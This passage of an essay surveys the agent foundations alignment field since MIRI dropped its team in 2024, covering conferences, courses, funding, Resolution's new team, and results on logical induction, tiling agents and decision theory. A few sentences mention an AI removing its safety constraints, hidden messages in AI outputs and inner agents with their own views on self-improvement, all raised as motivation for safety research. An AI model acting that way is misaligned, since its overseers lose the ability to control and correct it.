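The broad field had no conference yet when MIRI made its choice. Ammann (2024) announced the first one in *Announcing ILIAD* on 5 June 2024, nine days before MIRI's newsletter, and it opened two months after the team had gone. Abram Demski, a member of the team, recalled in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that he had by then spent months on the process that ended in the team's closure. Even the 2023 dialogue in favour of breadth came more than two years after MIRI began cutting back.

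So the broad venues can't have started the decline. MIRI put engineering ahead of agent foundations in 2017 and policy work ahead of it in 2023, and neither decision had anything to do with computational mechanics or singular learning theory. A narrower version of the displacement claim is still possible, that the broad field has made it harder for the original work to recover since 2024. Research on the core problems had lost its main employer and needed new people, funding and workplaces while the broad field was also recruiting and raising money.

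### The meetings

ILIAD is a large meeting on mathematical approaches to alignment, held each summer in Berkeley. The Agent Foundations conference at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh is much smaller. Iliad, an organisation that grew up around the Berkeley meeting, also ran the 2026 Agent Foundations conference.

*Proceedings of ILIAD* (Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel, 2025) puts attendance at the first ILIAD at about 120. The other sizes in the table are the organisers' plans. Those for the later ILIAD conferences come from *Announcing ILIAD2* (ILIAD, 2025) and *Announcing: ILIADIII: AENEID* (ILIAD). For Carnegie Mellon, the 2026 figure comes from *Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU* (Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2025) and the 2025 figure from the organisers of that year's meeting.

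| Meeting | Date | Size | Announced topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILIAD | 28 August–3 September 2024 | about 120 | Five tracks: computational mechanics, singular learning theory, agent foundations, causal incentives, "How It All Fits Together" |
| Agent Foundations, Carnegie Mellon | 2025 | 30–40 | Seventeen topics, compared below |
| ODYSSEY (second ILIAD) | 25–29 August 2025 | over 100 | Singular learning theory, agent foundations, causal incentives, computational mechanics, safety by debate, scalable oversight |
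| Agent Foundations, Carnegie Mellon | 2–6 March 2026 | about 35 | Six topics, compared below |
| AENEID (third ILIAD) | 3–7 August 2026 | 150–200 | The same six as ODYSSEY |

(Causal incentives research uses models of cause and effect to work out what an agent has reason to do. Scalable oversight covers ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves.)

The broad meeting has grown while the narrow one has stayed at about 35 people, which looks like dilution. But attendance at the narrow meeting has not fallen, and the organisation behind the broad meeting is helping to keep the narrow one going. Some people presumably attend both, so adding the attendance figures would not give the size of the field.

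The premise that everything now goes by one name also looks doubtful. ILIAD's organisers present it as a conference on alignment "with a mathematical focus", with agent foundations as one topic among several. In 2024 agent foundations had its own track under Daniel Herrmann, and singular learning theory had another. The organisers described the agent foundations track as using decision theory, logic, game theory and related tools to understand how agents "reason, cooperate, believe and desire", which is close to what MIRI meant by the term. Usage is not consistent, though, since Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel's report on the ILIAD proceedings is tagged "Agent Foundations" on LessWrong.

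Three of the eleven confirmed speakers for ILIAD in 2024, Garrabrant, Kosoy and Wentworth, were people whose work Soares had counted in 2022 as addressing part of the hard problem. Most of the others came from singular learning theory, computational mechanics and neighbouring areas. Speaker lists are meant to attract attendees, and ILIAD's is a weaker guide than most to what the conference covered, because participants propose and lead sessions themselves.

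The ILIAD organisers also publish papers, and their policy on what to accept resembles how MIRI chose its research topics. Riedel said they ask whether a topic is worth studying and whether any other venue could review it substantially better. They therefore avoid almost all interpretability research (the study of what goes on inside trained networks), because good journals already take it. MIRI left program verification off its 2014 agenda for a similar reason. This policy favours work that lacks another suitable venue, so a paper on logical uncertainty qualifies more easily than one on neural networks.

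The first issue, with nine papers, also showed a drawback of breadth. The organisers randomly assigned each author two papers to review, and Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel admitted that people often reviewed work outside their expertise. Random reviewing brings different approaches into contact, as Ammann wanted, but a specialist in learning theory may not be able to judge a paper on decision theory.

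### Two lists from Carnegie Mellon

The Carnegie Mellon meeting is the better place to look for drift, because it has kept the original name. The organisers announced seventeen topics in 2025 and six in 2026. The table matches each 2025 topic with the closest 2026 topic, though some of the matches are debatable.

| 2026 | 2025 |
|---|---|
| Decision theory | Logical and updateless decision theory; causal, evidential and logical decision theory compared; logical counterfactuals |
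| Learning theory | Infra-Bayesian learning theory |
| Abstractions and world models | Natural abstraction hypothesis; abstraction boundaries; multi-level world models; ontological crises |
| Causality | Logical causality |
| Logical induction | Logical inductors and reflective reasoning; foundations of reasoning under uncertainty |
| Bounded optimality | Bounded decision-making and resource-limited reasoning |
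| No heading | Reflective stability and fixed points; embedded agency; inner alignment and mesa-optimization; game theory and multi-agent systems; coordination problems and acausal trade |

A critic could cite the 2026 headings as evidence of neglect. Neither reflective stability, a core problem, nor embedded agency has a heading that year. "Infra-Bayesian learning theory" has become "learning theory", which could include singular learning theory. "Logical causality", which concerns what depends on a mathematical fact such as a program's output, has become "causality", which could include the causal incentives work from ILIAD.

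But the 2025 list comes from a long, playful invitation that told readers never to give in to "acausal blackmail" and offered topics the meeting "may" include, while the 2026 list is just six short headings. Anyone with a result on reflective stability could have presented it under logical induction or decision theory. Those two headings name core problems, as does world-models. Bounded optimality, the study of the best an agent can do with limited computing power, is close to the question of how an embedded agent should reason. The shorter list is therefore still mostly about the original subject. Showing drift would require counting the talks at both meetings.

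### What newcomers learn

Courses are better evidence than conferences of how the field is framed, because they show what newcomers learn before they form their own opinions. In April 2026, Iliad started the Iliad Intensive, a month-long, full-time course for people with strong backgrounds in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science. It accepted 16 of 40 applicants for the first round. Lang, Udell and Gietelink Oldenziel (2026) published the teaching materials in May as *The Iliad Intensive Course Materials*.

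The materials have nineteen taught modules, each meant to take a day. Logical uncertainty, reflective stability and decision theory share a single module, called "Agent Foundations". In about six and a half hours of teaching, it covers:

- coherence arguments, which say that an agent with inconsistent preferences can lose out for no gain
- Löb's theorem and the obstacle it creates for safe self-modification
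- tiling agents, which would preserve chosen properties in their successors
- logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements
- functional and updateless decision theory
- the thermodynamics of optimisation

Singular learning theory and computational mechanics get a day each. By this count, three of the core problems together get as much time as one imported tradition, or about 5% of the course. World-models get more time, with one module to themselves, another on abstractions that different agents might share, and a third that spends part of the day on AIXI. Counting all three modules in full brings the core problems to four of the nineteen days, about a fifth. That count is generous, because the world-models day draws on reinforcement learning, statistical physics and neuroscience as well as on questions MIRI asked.

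These shares are small, but Iliad presents the course as a broad introduction to technical alignment, with days on debate, hidden messages in AI outputs and the basics of training neural networks. The course spends one of its nineteen days on agent foundations. That would be a sign of neglect in a course on agent foundations, but it may be a lot for a general course.

The materials offer little support for the framing worry. Iliad introduces the agent foundations module by saying that people must reason about superintelligent agents before such systems exist and before they can learn from mistakes. This was MIRI's reason for the original agenda. The course teaches the old problems under the old name and learning theory under a different one. Its weakness is depth, because one day covers six topics and leaves little time for disputes about any of them. One reader was surprised to find the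 course claiming that any agent that reliably avoids certain kinds of loss must behave as if it were maximising a utility function (a numerical score for outcomes). He had written a post disputing that claim and thought he had mostly won the ensuing debate, but the course didn't mention it.

PIBBSS, which Ammann co-founded and which is now called Principles of Intelligence, ran a pilot research residency with Iliad. The two organisations have since turned it into the Intensive and a three-month fellowship. Fellows do individual research under a mentor, so there is no syllabus, and the share of core work depends on which mentors and fellows take part. Iliad (2026) said in *Announcing: Iliad's Fall 2026 Programs* that it would choose applicants by "estimated mathematical strength". Iliad does not ask for any particular interest in the core problems or in any other approach.

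The growth of these programmes shows how MIRI's original problems can become a smaller share of the field without losing researchers. Iliad announced six Intensives for 2026. With 16 to 30 people on each, the range Iliad has mentioned, about 100 to 180 people would spend a day on tiling agents and logical induction that year. Few of them may do anything with it. But if even five went on to work on these problems, that would be a large addition to such a small research area, though its share of the field would still look tiny because the other students would have chosen other topics.

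Where graduates can work after the course may matter more. Iliad says it wants to incubate new research groups similar to Timaeus, which applies singular learning theory, and Simplex, which applies computational mechanics. Graduates who liked those subjects already had organisations to join, but until 2026 those who liked tiling agents had no comparable place to go. Wentworth's selection model would predict that some of them move towards the subjects with jobs, though nobody has followed the April group to find out.

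### Who paid

MIRI dropped its agent foundations team even though it could evidently have kept paying for some of it, and preferred to spend the money elsewhere. It spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023 and expected to end 2024 with about $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years. It had not run a formal fundraiser since 2019, and it expected its spending to rise in 2025 as it hired people for communications and governance. These figures cover all of MIRI, so they don't show what the agent foundations team cost.

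MIRI's former researchers had a harder time. In August 2024 Demski wrote that he had been out of a job for a little over a month and had not secured funding. He had spent much of his research time that year on MIRI's decision, and then on grant applications and job hunting. He set up a page on Patreon, a site where supporters make monthly payments, and one person soon signed up at $500 a month. A reader suggested adding a $10,000 tier, thinking it would pay for a full-time researcher. People inside and outside MIRI had advised Demski to continue with roughly the same work, so he went back to tiling agents. He wanted to find out when AI systems would preserve safety properties in their successors and when people could justifiably trust an AI.

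A small organisation called AFFINE (Agent Foundations Field Network) applied for money on behalf of several former MIRI researchers to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which makes grants for work on risks to humanity's future. One of the people involved reported in the comments on MIRI's newsletter that AFFINE had received only "relatively small amounts", and he expected the researchers to keep applying for grants individually. Another commenter's biggest problem with the researchers' split from MIRI was that they still had no new institutional home.

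This is the best documentary evidence of a shortage, but it is hard to say what caused it. Funders may have preferred approaches that were already producing results. They may also have agreed with MIRI's leaders, who knew this work better than almost anyone and had just decided it was too slow. Funders also had no organisation to support. The AFFINE commenter had said earlier that the team had not settled on a leadership structure or an agenda, though he and another commenter thought individuals following their own ideas might be better anyway. None of these people said that a grant had gone to singular learning theory or computational mechanics instead.

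The funding shortage weakens one argument that broader work has not displaced work on MIRI's original problems. That argument relied on Soares's 2022 report that MIRI was willing to pay for nearly all the new work he saw on the hard problem. After June 2024, even MIRI's former staff had to look for funding elsewhere, so the two kinds of work could compete for grants.

The money available for alignment then grew quickly. In July 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched the Alignment Project, a funding programme with over £15 million from a coalition that included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. It added £12 million when it announced its first 60 grants, bringing the total to £27 million. UK AISI defines alignment research to include any work on making AI follow human intentions, avoid harmful side effects and stay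 under human control. Most research on the core problems could count, but so could a great deal of other work, so the total doesn't show how much went to logical uncertainty or decision theory. If funding for those problems stayed the same, their share of alignment money fell sharply.

### A team inside a broad organisation

In June 2026, researchers from UK AISI's alignment team and from Timaeus founded a nonprofit called Sequent, according to Import AI (2026), a weekly newsletter on AI research. They soon renamed it Resolution. It is deliberately broad, and its founders want to run many research projects in parallel, any of which could fail, in the hope that at least one gives good reason to expect a superintelligent system to be safe before anyone trains it. Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years and to raise $100–150 million initially. Even $100 million is thirteen times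 what MIRI spent in its most expensive recent year.

Agent foundations had a minor place in the founding plan. The founders listed it under game theory, one of their five areas of interest, between the design of rules for self-interested agents and the study of games between programs that can read each other's code. They expected some of the deeper ideas from agent foundations to have a more practical use as additions to methods for today's language models.

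Resolution then hired much of the core of the old field. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen named the members as himself, Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni, and said the team would continue "in the spirit of" MIRI's team. Its projects include a theory of concepts, the conditions under which one agent can trust another, and better foundations for game theory. He recommended starting with *Embedded Agency* to understand the motivation. The team plans to recruit more experienced researchers soon, and interns and junior researchers later.

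The displacement claim fits poorly with this history. MIRI, which posed the core problems, stopped supporting work on them. Two years later Resolution, a broad organisation led partly by people from singular learning theory, gave two of MIRI's best-known researchers a place to continue. The decisions differed partly because MIRI's leaders had to judge whether agent foundations deserved their limited attention, and decided it did not, while Resolution's founders only needed to think it was worth including among several long shots.

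There are reasons to be cautious. The team's five members would make up 6% to 13% of Resolution at its planned size, unless the team grows too. An organisation that wants results within a few years may push its theorists towards language models, and Gillen seems aware of a risk like this. He wrote that without curiosity as a motive "it's easy to slip away from the deep confusions" that researchers ultimately need to resolve. He also said that joining did not mean he endorsed the rest of Resolution's work, and he worried that its efforts to automate research might speed up AI progress generally. Like MIRI's leaders, he thinks the team's work is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon, and he ranks efforts to delay it above technical safety research in general.

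Resolution's founders themselves worried that experienced researchers who could start new groups were already scarce, and that Resolution might worsen the shortage by hiring them. They did not plan to take on people who still needed substantial mentoring, and feared that this could reduce opportunities for younger researchers with their own ideas. They said they would urge funders to support smaller organisations and might eventually pass on some money themselves. A large, broad organisation could plausibly harm narrow work in these ways, though the people Resolution has hired so far include the narrow team.

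### The missing comparison

These records don't show what would have happened if the field had kept to MIRI's problems. A physicist who came to ILIAD in 2024 for the computational mechanics track would probably have stayed in physics without it, so his choice of topic didn't take a researcher away from decision theory. But a mathematics graduate who wanted to work on alignment and had no favourite approach might take the Intensive and then join a group working on singular learning theory. A narrower course might have made her a decision theorist, or it might have put her off applying.

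Telling these cases apart would require asking applicants before they arrive what they plan to work on, then checking a year or two later what they are working on. Funding records would help if they showed which applications funders rejected and what they funded instead. The closest thing to a trial of the narrow approach is MIRI itself, which employed people to work on the core problems for about a decade and then let them go. But its leaders gave up largely because AI was advancing faster than their theory, which would have been true whatever the field was called.

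## What has been achieved on the original problems since 2016

Of the three problems at the centre of the dispute, logical uncertainty had one big success, in 2016. An obstacle in formal logic held up work on reflective stability for years, but the work has started to progress again now that researchers are trying to do without formal proof. Decision theory has rules that do well on its famous puzzles, but they depend on a notion nobody knows how to define.

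### A market in mathematical statements

Ordinary probability theory sets a standard for beliefs about logical facts that a reasoner with limited time can't meet. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. A truth of arithmetic follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2, so if the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, an ideal Bayesian has to be as sure of this as of 1 + 1 = 2. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), written by five researchers at MIRI, proposed a weaker standard that a reasoner with limited time can meet.

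"Logical Induction" treats the reasoner's probabilities as prices in a stock market. Every sentence in a formal language, such as that of arithmetic, has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. If the reasoner gives a sentence a probability of 50%, anyone can buy or sell that share for 50 cents. Each day, a slow theorem prover publishes a few more proven statements. A trader is a program that decides what to buy and sell based on the day's prices. It *exploits* the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. Winnings or losses are possible if they would result from some way of labeling sentences true or false that is consistent with what the prover has published so far. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no efficiently computable trader can exploit the market, where an efficiently computable trader is one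 whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days.

This requirement has many consequences. If the price of a sentence kept swinging forever between less than 40 cents and more than 60, a trader could repeatedly buy a share at the low price and sell it at the high one, making at least 20 cents each time. So a logical inductor's prices have to settle down. Similar arguments show that the final prices are consistent with logic, and that a price never settles at $1 unless the sentence is provable, or at $0 unless it can be disproved. If a simple program can list a series of theorems, the inductor learns to price them close to $1, often long before the prover reaches them. If no efficient method can predict the digits of π, the inductor learns to give "the *n*th digit is a 7" a probability of about 10%.

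According to the 2014 agenda, nobody knew which properties good reasoning of this kind should have. In a shorter account, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) list twelve properties that people had asked for, some as far back as 1950. They designed logical inductors to have only two of these, being computable and hard to exploit, and the other ten followed from those two.

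They also gave an algorithm that meets the standard. It goes through every efficient trader, limits how much each can lose, and combines them into one trading firm, giving less weight to traders further down the list. On day *n* it searches for prices at which the firm can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars, whatever turns out to be true. The firm's total winnings therefore stay below a dollar, which prevents any trader in it from making unlimited profits.

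Such prices exist only because the rules make traders respond to prices gradually. For example, a sentence might be true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. If traders could all buy below 50 cents and all sell at 50 cents or above, no price would balance the market. When they respond gradually, some price always balances it, so the inductor can have accurate beliefs about its own beliefs without paradox. It also comes to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones, which matters for reflective stability.

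Garrabrant and colleagues called the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It is extremely slow. They proved that, for any logical inductor, no program can work out how long the price of each provable sentence will take to get close to $1. If one could, watching the prices would be enough to decide whether any given sentence is provable, which no general method can do. Users also can't direct an inductor's computation toward a particular question, such as Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above two is the sum of two primes).

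The most important gap for the rest of the agenda concerns impossible suppositions. In 1993, a mathematician could sensibly say that if Fermat's last theorem were false, a certain type of elliptic curve would exist. The theorem was proved a year later, so in strict logic its falsehood now implies everything, including 1 = 2. A logical inductor probably has reasonable beliefs about such a supposition while the question is open, but nobody has proved that it must. Agents need these beliefs to choose between options, because if an agent is a deterministic program, all but one of its options are logically impossible, and it still has to consider what would happen if it took them.

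In 2023, Demski worked with Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon University to adapt logical induction to decisions. Their agent has a set of advisers, each of which recommends an action and promises a payoff. Roughly, the agent must earn on average at least what it expected, and it must eventually expect at least as much as any adviser with a good record promises. This partly fills a gap in logical induction, which produces beliefs but does not choose actions.

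Researchers disagree about how valuable logical induction is for alignment. One admirer thinks the algorithm matters only as proof that the standard can be met, and that the standard defines exactly what it means never to get permanently stuck in a mistaken way of thinking. An agent foundations researcher called logical induction a genius technical insight, but thought random philosophy was about as valuable for alignment.

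### How proof blocks trust

The early work on reflective stability considered agents that act only on proof. Suppose an agent takes an action only after proving in some formal system, *T*, that the action is good. It would like to build a successor that follows the same rule but is much faster. Löb's theorem, from 1955, gets in the way. If *T* can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true", then *T* can prove *P*. The argument goes as follows:

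1. Build a sentence *S* that is equivalent to "if *S* is provable, then *P*".
2. Suppose *S* is provable. Then it is also provable that *S* is provable, and combining the two gives a proof of *P*. So *T* can prove that if *S* is provable, *P* is provable.
3. By assumption, *T* can also prove that if *P* is provable, *P* is true. So it can prove that if *S* is provable, *P* is true.
4. The last statement is equivalent to *S*, so *T* has now proved *S*. *P* follows.

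Now return to the agent and its successor:

1. The agent will build the successor only if it can prove in *T* that everything the successor does will be good.
2. It can't predict what a faster thinker will do. It knows only that the successor will never act without a proof in *T* that the action is good.
3. It therefore needs to prove, for every action, "if *T* proves that this action is good, then it is good".
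4. By Löb's theorem, it can do this only for actions that *T* already proves to be good. If it could do it for every action, *T* would prove that every action is good, including disastrous ones, and its proofs would be worthless.

The agent can't approve a successor that uses the same reasoning it does. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) explains why this is worse than ordinary problems of trust. The agent can accept another agent's verdict on one particular action, but to approve a successor it must vouch in advance for every verdict the successor might reach, and it can't do that even for its own verdicts.

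An agent could reason in a stronger system that proves *T* sound, and give its successor only *T*. But the successor would then have to give its own successor something weaker, so in a long line of self-improving machines, each could prove less than the one before. Yudkowsky and his colleague Marcello Herreshoff described the problem in 2013 while looking for *tiling* agents, which can approve successors of their own kind indefinitely. The wiki page *Tiling Agents* explains that in the proof-based setting, trust means a formal proof that whatever the later agents conclude will be true.

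Researchers soon found some ways around the obstacle, though with drawbacks. Two early constructions produce an endless line of agents in which each can justify switching on the next and none falls below a fixed level of mathematical strength. *Paradoxes of rational agency* calls them clever but says they have "a nonstandard flavor". It suggests letting the second agent think but not act, so that the first agent can judge each conclusion as it comes. For a machine that rewrites itself, this could mean preventing it from changing some of its code. That may be good engineering, but it avoids the question of how an agent could safely change all of itself.

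The obstacle also arises outside MIRI's setup. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once agents can form sentences about themselves. Most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy rely on these logics. The paper offers two replacements that avoid the inconsistency and remain plausible accounts of human-like knowledge and belief.

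Whether the obstacle matters in practice depends on whether an agent needs proofs. In an early forum discussion, one participant imagined a person uploaded to a computer who edits their own mind a billion times. He thought ordinary human reasoning would never give enough confidence in each edit, so the person would need formally verified proofs. But he conceded that if someone could show ordinary reasoning was good enough, Löb's theorem would probably not matter much.

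### From proof to probability

Demski has moved away from relying on proofs. *Seeking Collaborators*, his call for help from late 2024, set out a plan for research on tiling. In the discussion below it, he wrote that he had lost interest in the Löbian approach. He thought proving safety properties of the whole system was a better plan than trying to prove every action safe, and that probabilistic results could be strong enough with "much less suspicious-looking solutions".

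He thinks tiling matters even if nobody ever lets an AI rewrite itself. If an AI would remove its safety constraints given the chance, the people running it are effectively in conflict with it. He also uses tiling to test decision theories, because a theory fails by its own standards if an agent using it would choose to replace it. Most existing theories fail this test.

The results at the time were modest. Reflective oracles, an earlier MIRI tool, let agents with probabilistic beliefs reason about one another, but only by assuming the agents can foresee the output of any computation, including their own. This assumption removes the hard part, trusting an agent whose actions you can't predict. Eisenstat had a limited tiling result for agents that use logical induction. Demski thought this area had the easiest remaining theorems. But he could imagine researchers solving all of it without learning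 much about how people can trust AIs, because it assumes the AI's values are completely specified. He wanted to extend the theory to values that are unknown even to the people who hold them.

Demski and two new co-authors, Hsia and Rapoport, proved a further tiling theorem in 2025. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unreviewed paper on a personal website, restates it. The theorem concerns an agent that follows a simple version of updateless decision theory. For each thing it might observe, the agent picks the action with the highest expected payoff under its original beliefs. Under the theorem's assumptions, this agent never strictly prefers modifying itself to taking its best ordinary action. One assumption is that rewriting yourself to do something later is worth exactly as much as doing it later without the rewrite. The agent must also know how it makes decisions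 and expect its choices in different situations to fit together.

The theorem also assumes that the agent is logically omniscient, so its progress on reflective stability does not address logical uncertainty. The website paper tries to remove this assumption by arguing that the agent's errors add up without being amplified, and that their average shrinks to zero as the agent learns. But this argument requires either an extra condition on how the agent's choices in different situations are related, or a commitment to keep exploring.

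Demski still expects reasoning like Löb's to matter for cooperation between AIs that each want to cooperate only if the other will. He hopes to replace Löb's theorem there with James Payor's lemma. Write □*x* for "*x* is provable". The lemma states that if a system proves "if □(□*x* → *x*), then *x*", it proves *x*. Since *x* trivially implies □*x* → *x*, a proof of *x* would give a proof of □*x* → *x*, and *x* would then follow by assumption. The system has therefore proved □*x* → *x*, so □(□*x* → *x*) holds, and *x* follows by the same assumption. The argument needs no self-referential sentence like *S* and never uses the step from "provable" to "provably provable", so it may be easier to adapt to agents that have high confidence rather than proof.

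A reader of Demski's post wondered whether work on tiling is necessary, since an AI could become very capable even if developers kept its basic learning algorithm fixed. Demski replied that if nobody fully understands the algorithm, nobody can rule out that it contains inner agents with their own opinions about self-improvement. The reader thought that good enough guarantees about the whole system would already show that such agents were contained. Today's AI systems are closer to what the reader had in mind than to the self-rewriting machines of the 2014 agenda, so the relevance of tiling depends a lot on who is right.

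### Repairing the five-and-ten agent

In the five-and-ten problem, the agent takes the ten unless it finds a proof that the ten is worthless, so a spurious proof of this leads it to take the five. *Embedded Agency* shows that an agent can make the same mistake even if its search treats the options equally. Suppose the agent looks for any proof about what its actions would earn, starting with the shortest. In a simple world, it finds the genuine proofs quickly and takes the ten. As the world becomes harder to predict, genuine proofs get longer but spurious ones hardly do, so in a complicated enough world the agent finds a spurious proof first.

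Adding uncertainty doesn't help much. An agent that is 95% sure it faces this choice can still make the usual mistake within that 95%. Or suppose a robot almost always takes the left path, and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It correctly expects that going right would be a disaster, because a robot with damaged circuits does harmful things. If it goes left for this reason, it has learned nothing about the right-hand path. Making the agent occasionally try each action at random works better if it plays similar games often enough to learn from them, but this is little help with a decision that comes up only once, such as whether to build a particular successor.

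An agent could also refuse to be bound by proofs about itself. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) presents this as a dilemma. An agent that goes along with a proof of what it will do is open to spurious proofs, while one that is willing to defy such a proof runs into the troll bridge problem. Suppose an agent follows the rule that it crosses a bridge if it ever proves it won't. A troll will destroy the bridge if the agent crosses because of this rule, which could happen only if the agent's logic were inconsistent. Otherwise crossing is safe and worthwhile. If the agent had a proof that crossing leads to disaster, the rule would be its only reason to cross, and the troll would destroy the bridge. So if "crossing leads to disaster" is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem the agent can therefore prove it, and it never crosses a safe bridge.

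### What the new decision theories settle

Other work on decision theory leaves proofs aside and asks which rule of choice does best when others can predict the agent. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, propose that an agent should treat its decision as the output of a mathematical function, and ask which output of that function would have the best results. Anything else that computes the same function, such as a copy of the agent or a good predictor's model of it, will produce the same output. They compare this with causal decision theory, which considers only what an action would bring about, and evidential decision theory, which treats the action as evidence about the world. They claim that functional decision theory beats one or both in three standard puzzles:

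- **Newcomb's problem.** A reliable predictor has put $1 million in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave behind a second box containing $1,000. A causal agent takes both boxes, since the money is already there or not, and usually gets $1,000. A functional agent takes only the closed box and usually gets the million.
- **The smoking lesion.** In an imaginary world, smoking is harmless, but one genetic defect causes both cancer and a taste for smoking. An evidential agent gives up smoking because it would be bad news about its genes. A functional agent smokes and loses nothing.
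- **Parfit's hitchhiker.** A driver will rescue someone from the desert only if she can tell that the person will pay her once they reach town. Causal and evidential agents would see no reason to pay once they were safe, so she leaves them there. A functional agent would pay, and lives.

*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) describes the difference between evidential, causal and functional decision theory in terms of how much an agent changes its picture of the world when it imagines an action it may not take. An evidential agent changes a lot, a causal agent changes as little as possible, and a functional agent is somewhere in between.

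*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) separates the kind of imaginary world an agent builds from whether the agent updates on its observations before choosing, which is what updateless decision theory changes. Evidential, causal and functional agents can each be updateless or not, which gives six theories. An updateless causal agent takes one box in the paper's examples but still defects in its prisoner's dilemma, while an updateless evidential agent cooperates, so updatelessness is enough for some puzzles but not all. The paper uses tools from causal incentives research, and MacDermott, who argued for breadth in the 2023 dialogue, co-wrote it. It is a small example of what supporters of breadth hope for, although it clarifies existing theories without repairing them.

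The paper's definition of a functional agent needs repair because it has the agent intervene in a "logical-causal model". Such a model would show what else would be different if a function's output were different, and nobody knows how to construct one in general. Soares and Fallenstein had already met this problem in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015). They asked which laws of logic break when an agent supposes that its program outputs something it doesn't, and how that affects other statements. They weren't sure that these questions had answers, but hoped that a theory of logical uncertainty would help. Logical induction, which came a year later, is such a theory, but it guarantees nothing about impossible suppositions. So in 2017, the central term in functional decision theory still had no definition.

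Wei Dai thinks that MIRI presented its version of his updateless decision theory too confidently. In a 2023 essay, *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, he suggested that philosophers might have taken more interest if MIRI had said that this line of thought makes decision theory stranger than anyone had realised. He lists several open problems besides logical counterfactuals. In one, a few agents that follow causal decision theory are hidden in a population of agents that cooperate with their own kind. If everyone is paired at random for a single prisoner's dilemma, the hidden agents defect against cooperators and do best, and it is unclear what that implies about a theory recommended because its followers do well. Dai also notes that updateless decision theory assumes an agent can read its own source code and work out which other decisions depend on the same computation.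 People can't do this, so it is unclear how they should apply the theory.

### The record since 2018

Much of the later work at MIRI was on different questions. Garrabrant's Cartesian frames describe a situation as a grid, with the agent's options as rows, the environment's as columns, and a way the world could turn out in each cell. The same world can fit many grids, so one can study where an agent ends and the rest of the world begins. His finite factored sets are about time and cause. Standard methods for inferring causes from data start with a list of variables, but Garrabrant started with the set of possible outcomes and looked at all the ways of splitting it into independent factors. This lets one infer what came before what without choosing the variables first. His later work on "geometric rationality" explored alternatives to maximising expected utility.

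Eisenstat's condensation is a theory of concepts. Roughly, it concerns how to store knowledge so that any particular question needs only a small part of it, and when two observers who do this well will arrive at matching concepts. It bears on the diamond problem in the 2014 agenda and has similar aims to Wentworth's work on natural abstractions.

| Year | Result | Core problem | Authors and where they worked |
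|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Cartesian frames | World-models: the boundary between agent and environment | Garrabrant, MIRI |
| 2021 | Finite factored sets | World-models: time and cause | Garrabrant, MIRI |
| 2022 | Geometric rationality | Decision theory | Garrabrant, MIRI |
| 2023 | Bounded inductive agents | Logical uncertainty and decision theory | Oesterheld and Conitzer, Carnegie Mellon; Demski, MIRI |
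| 2023 | Taxonomy of six decision theories | Decision theory | MacDermott and colleagues, Imperial College London and Google DeepMind |
| 2025 | Condensation | World-models: concepts | Eisenstat, formerly of MIRI |
| 2025 | Tiling theorem for updateless agents | Reflective stability | Demski, formerly of MIRI, with Hsia and Rapoport |

If *Löb-Safe Logics*, from August 2024, is counted, the list has five results from the four and a half years before MIRI's team left and three from the roughly two years since, a little over one a year in both periods. A different choice of results would change the numbers, and published work is an incomplete measure, since Demski mentions many unpublished results and ideas on tiling. Still, there is no sign of a collapse after mid-2024. Working conditions have changed much more clearly. MIRI employed Garrabrant throughout his three projects, whereas Demski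 noted when announcing his tiling project that nobody was paying him for it. Resolution's team is too new to have made a difference.

The table also shows that researchers had drifted away from parts of the original list well before there was a broad field to draw them away. After *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant's main projects were about boundaries, time and utility. By late 2024, Demski knew of nobody else who had worked on tiling and was still doing so. Altair has worked independently since 2022, mostly on what it means for a system to optimise. In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, he calls functional decision theory and game theory core topics but leaves them out because they are "comparatively well-trodden by MIRI" and never interested him as much. These researchers followed their own sense of which question to ask next, as Garrabrant had when he got to logical induction, and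 none of them left for singular learning theory or computational mechanics.

### Too few people or the wrong problems

Some people think that progress has been slow because hardly anyone has tried. In a forum debate about whether a century would be enough to solve alignment, one participant said that humanity had not made even a half-serious attempt. He estimated that a dozen more people of Garrabrant's calibre at each of a dozen universities would roughly match the effort in fields that have made significant progress in a decade, and added that even some fields of that size get nowhere. Another participant guessed that all the money ever spent on AI safety and governance would not pay for one year of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, which costs about €1.2 billion a year. He said he would have felt very good about the progress so far if there were no deadline.

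The person they were answering thought that the best ten years of agent foundations had covered less than a tenth of the ground. He doubted that more people would fix this. By his estimate, the number of people working on "alignment" had grown about a hundredfold, and most of the newcomers had avoided the real problem. He expected most plans for adding researchers to have the same result. This is the critics' worry about dilution, but it is also a reason to doubt that a narrower field could have made faster progress by recruiting more people.

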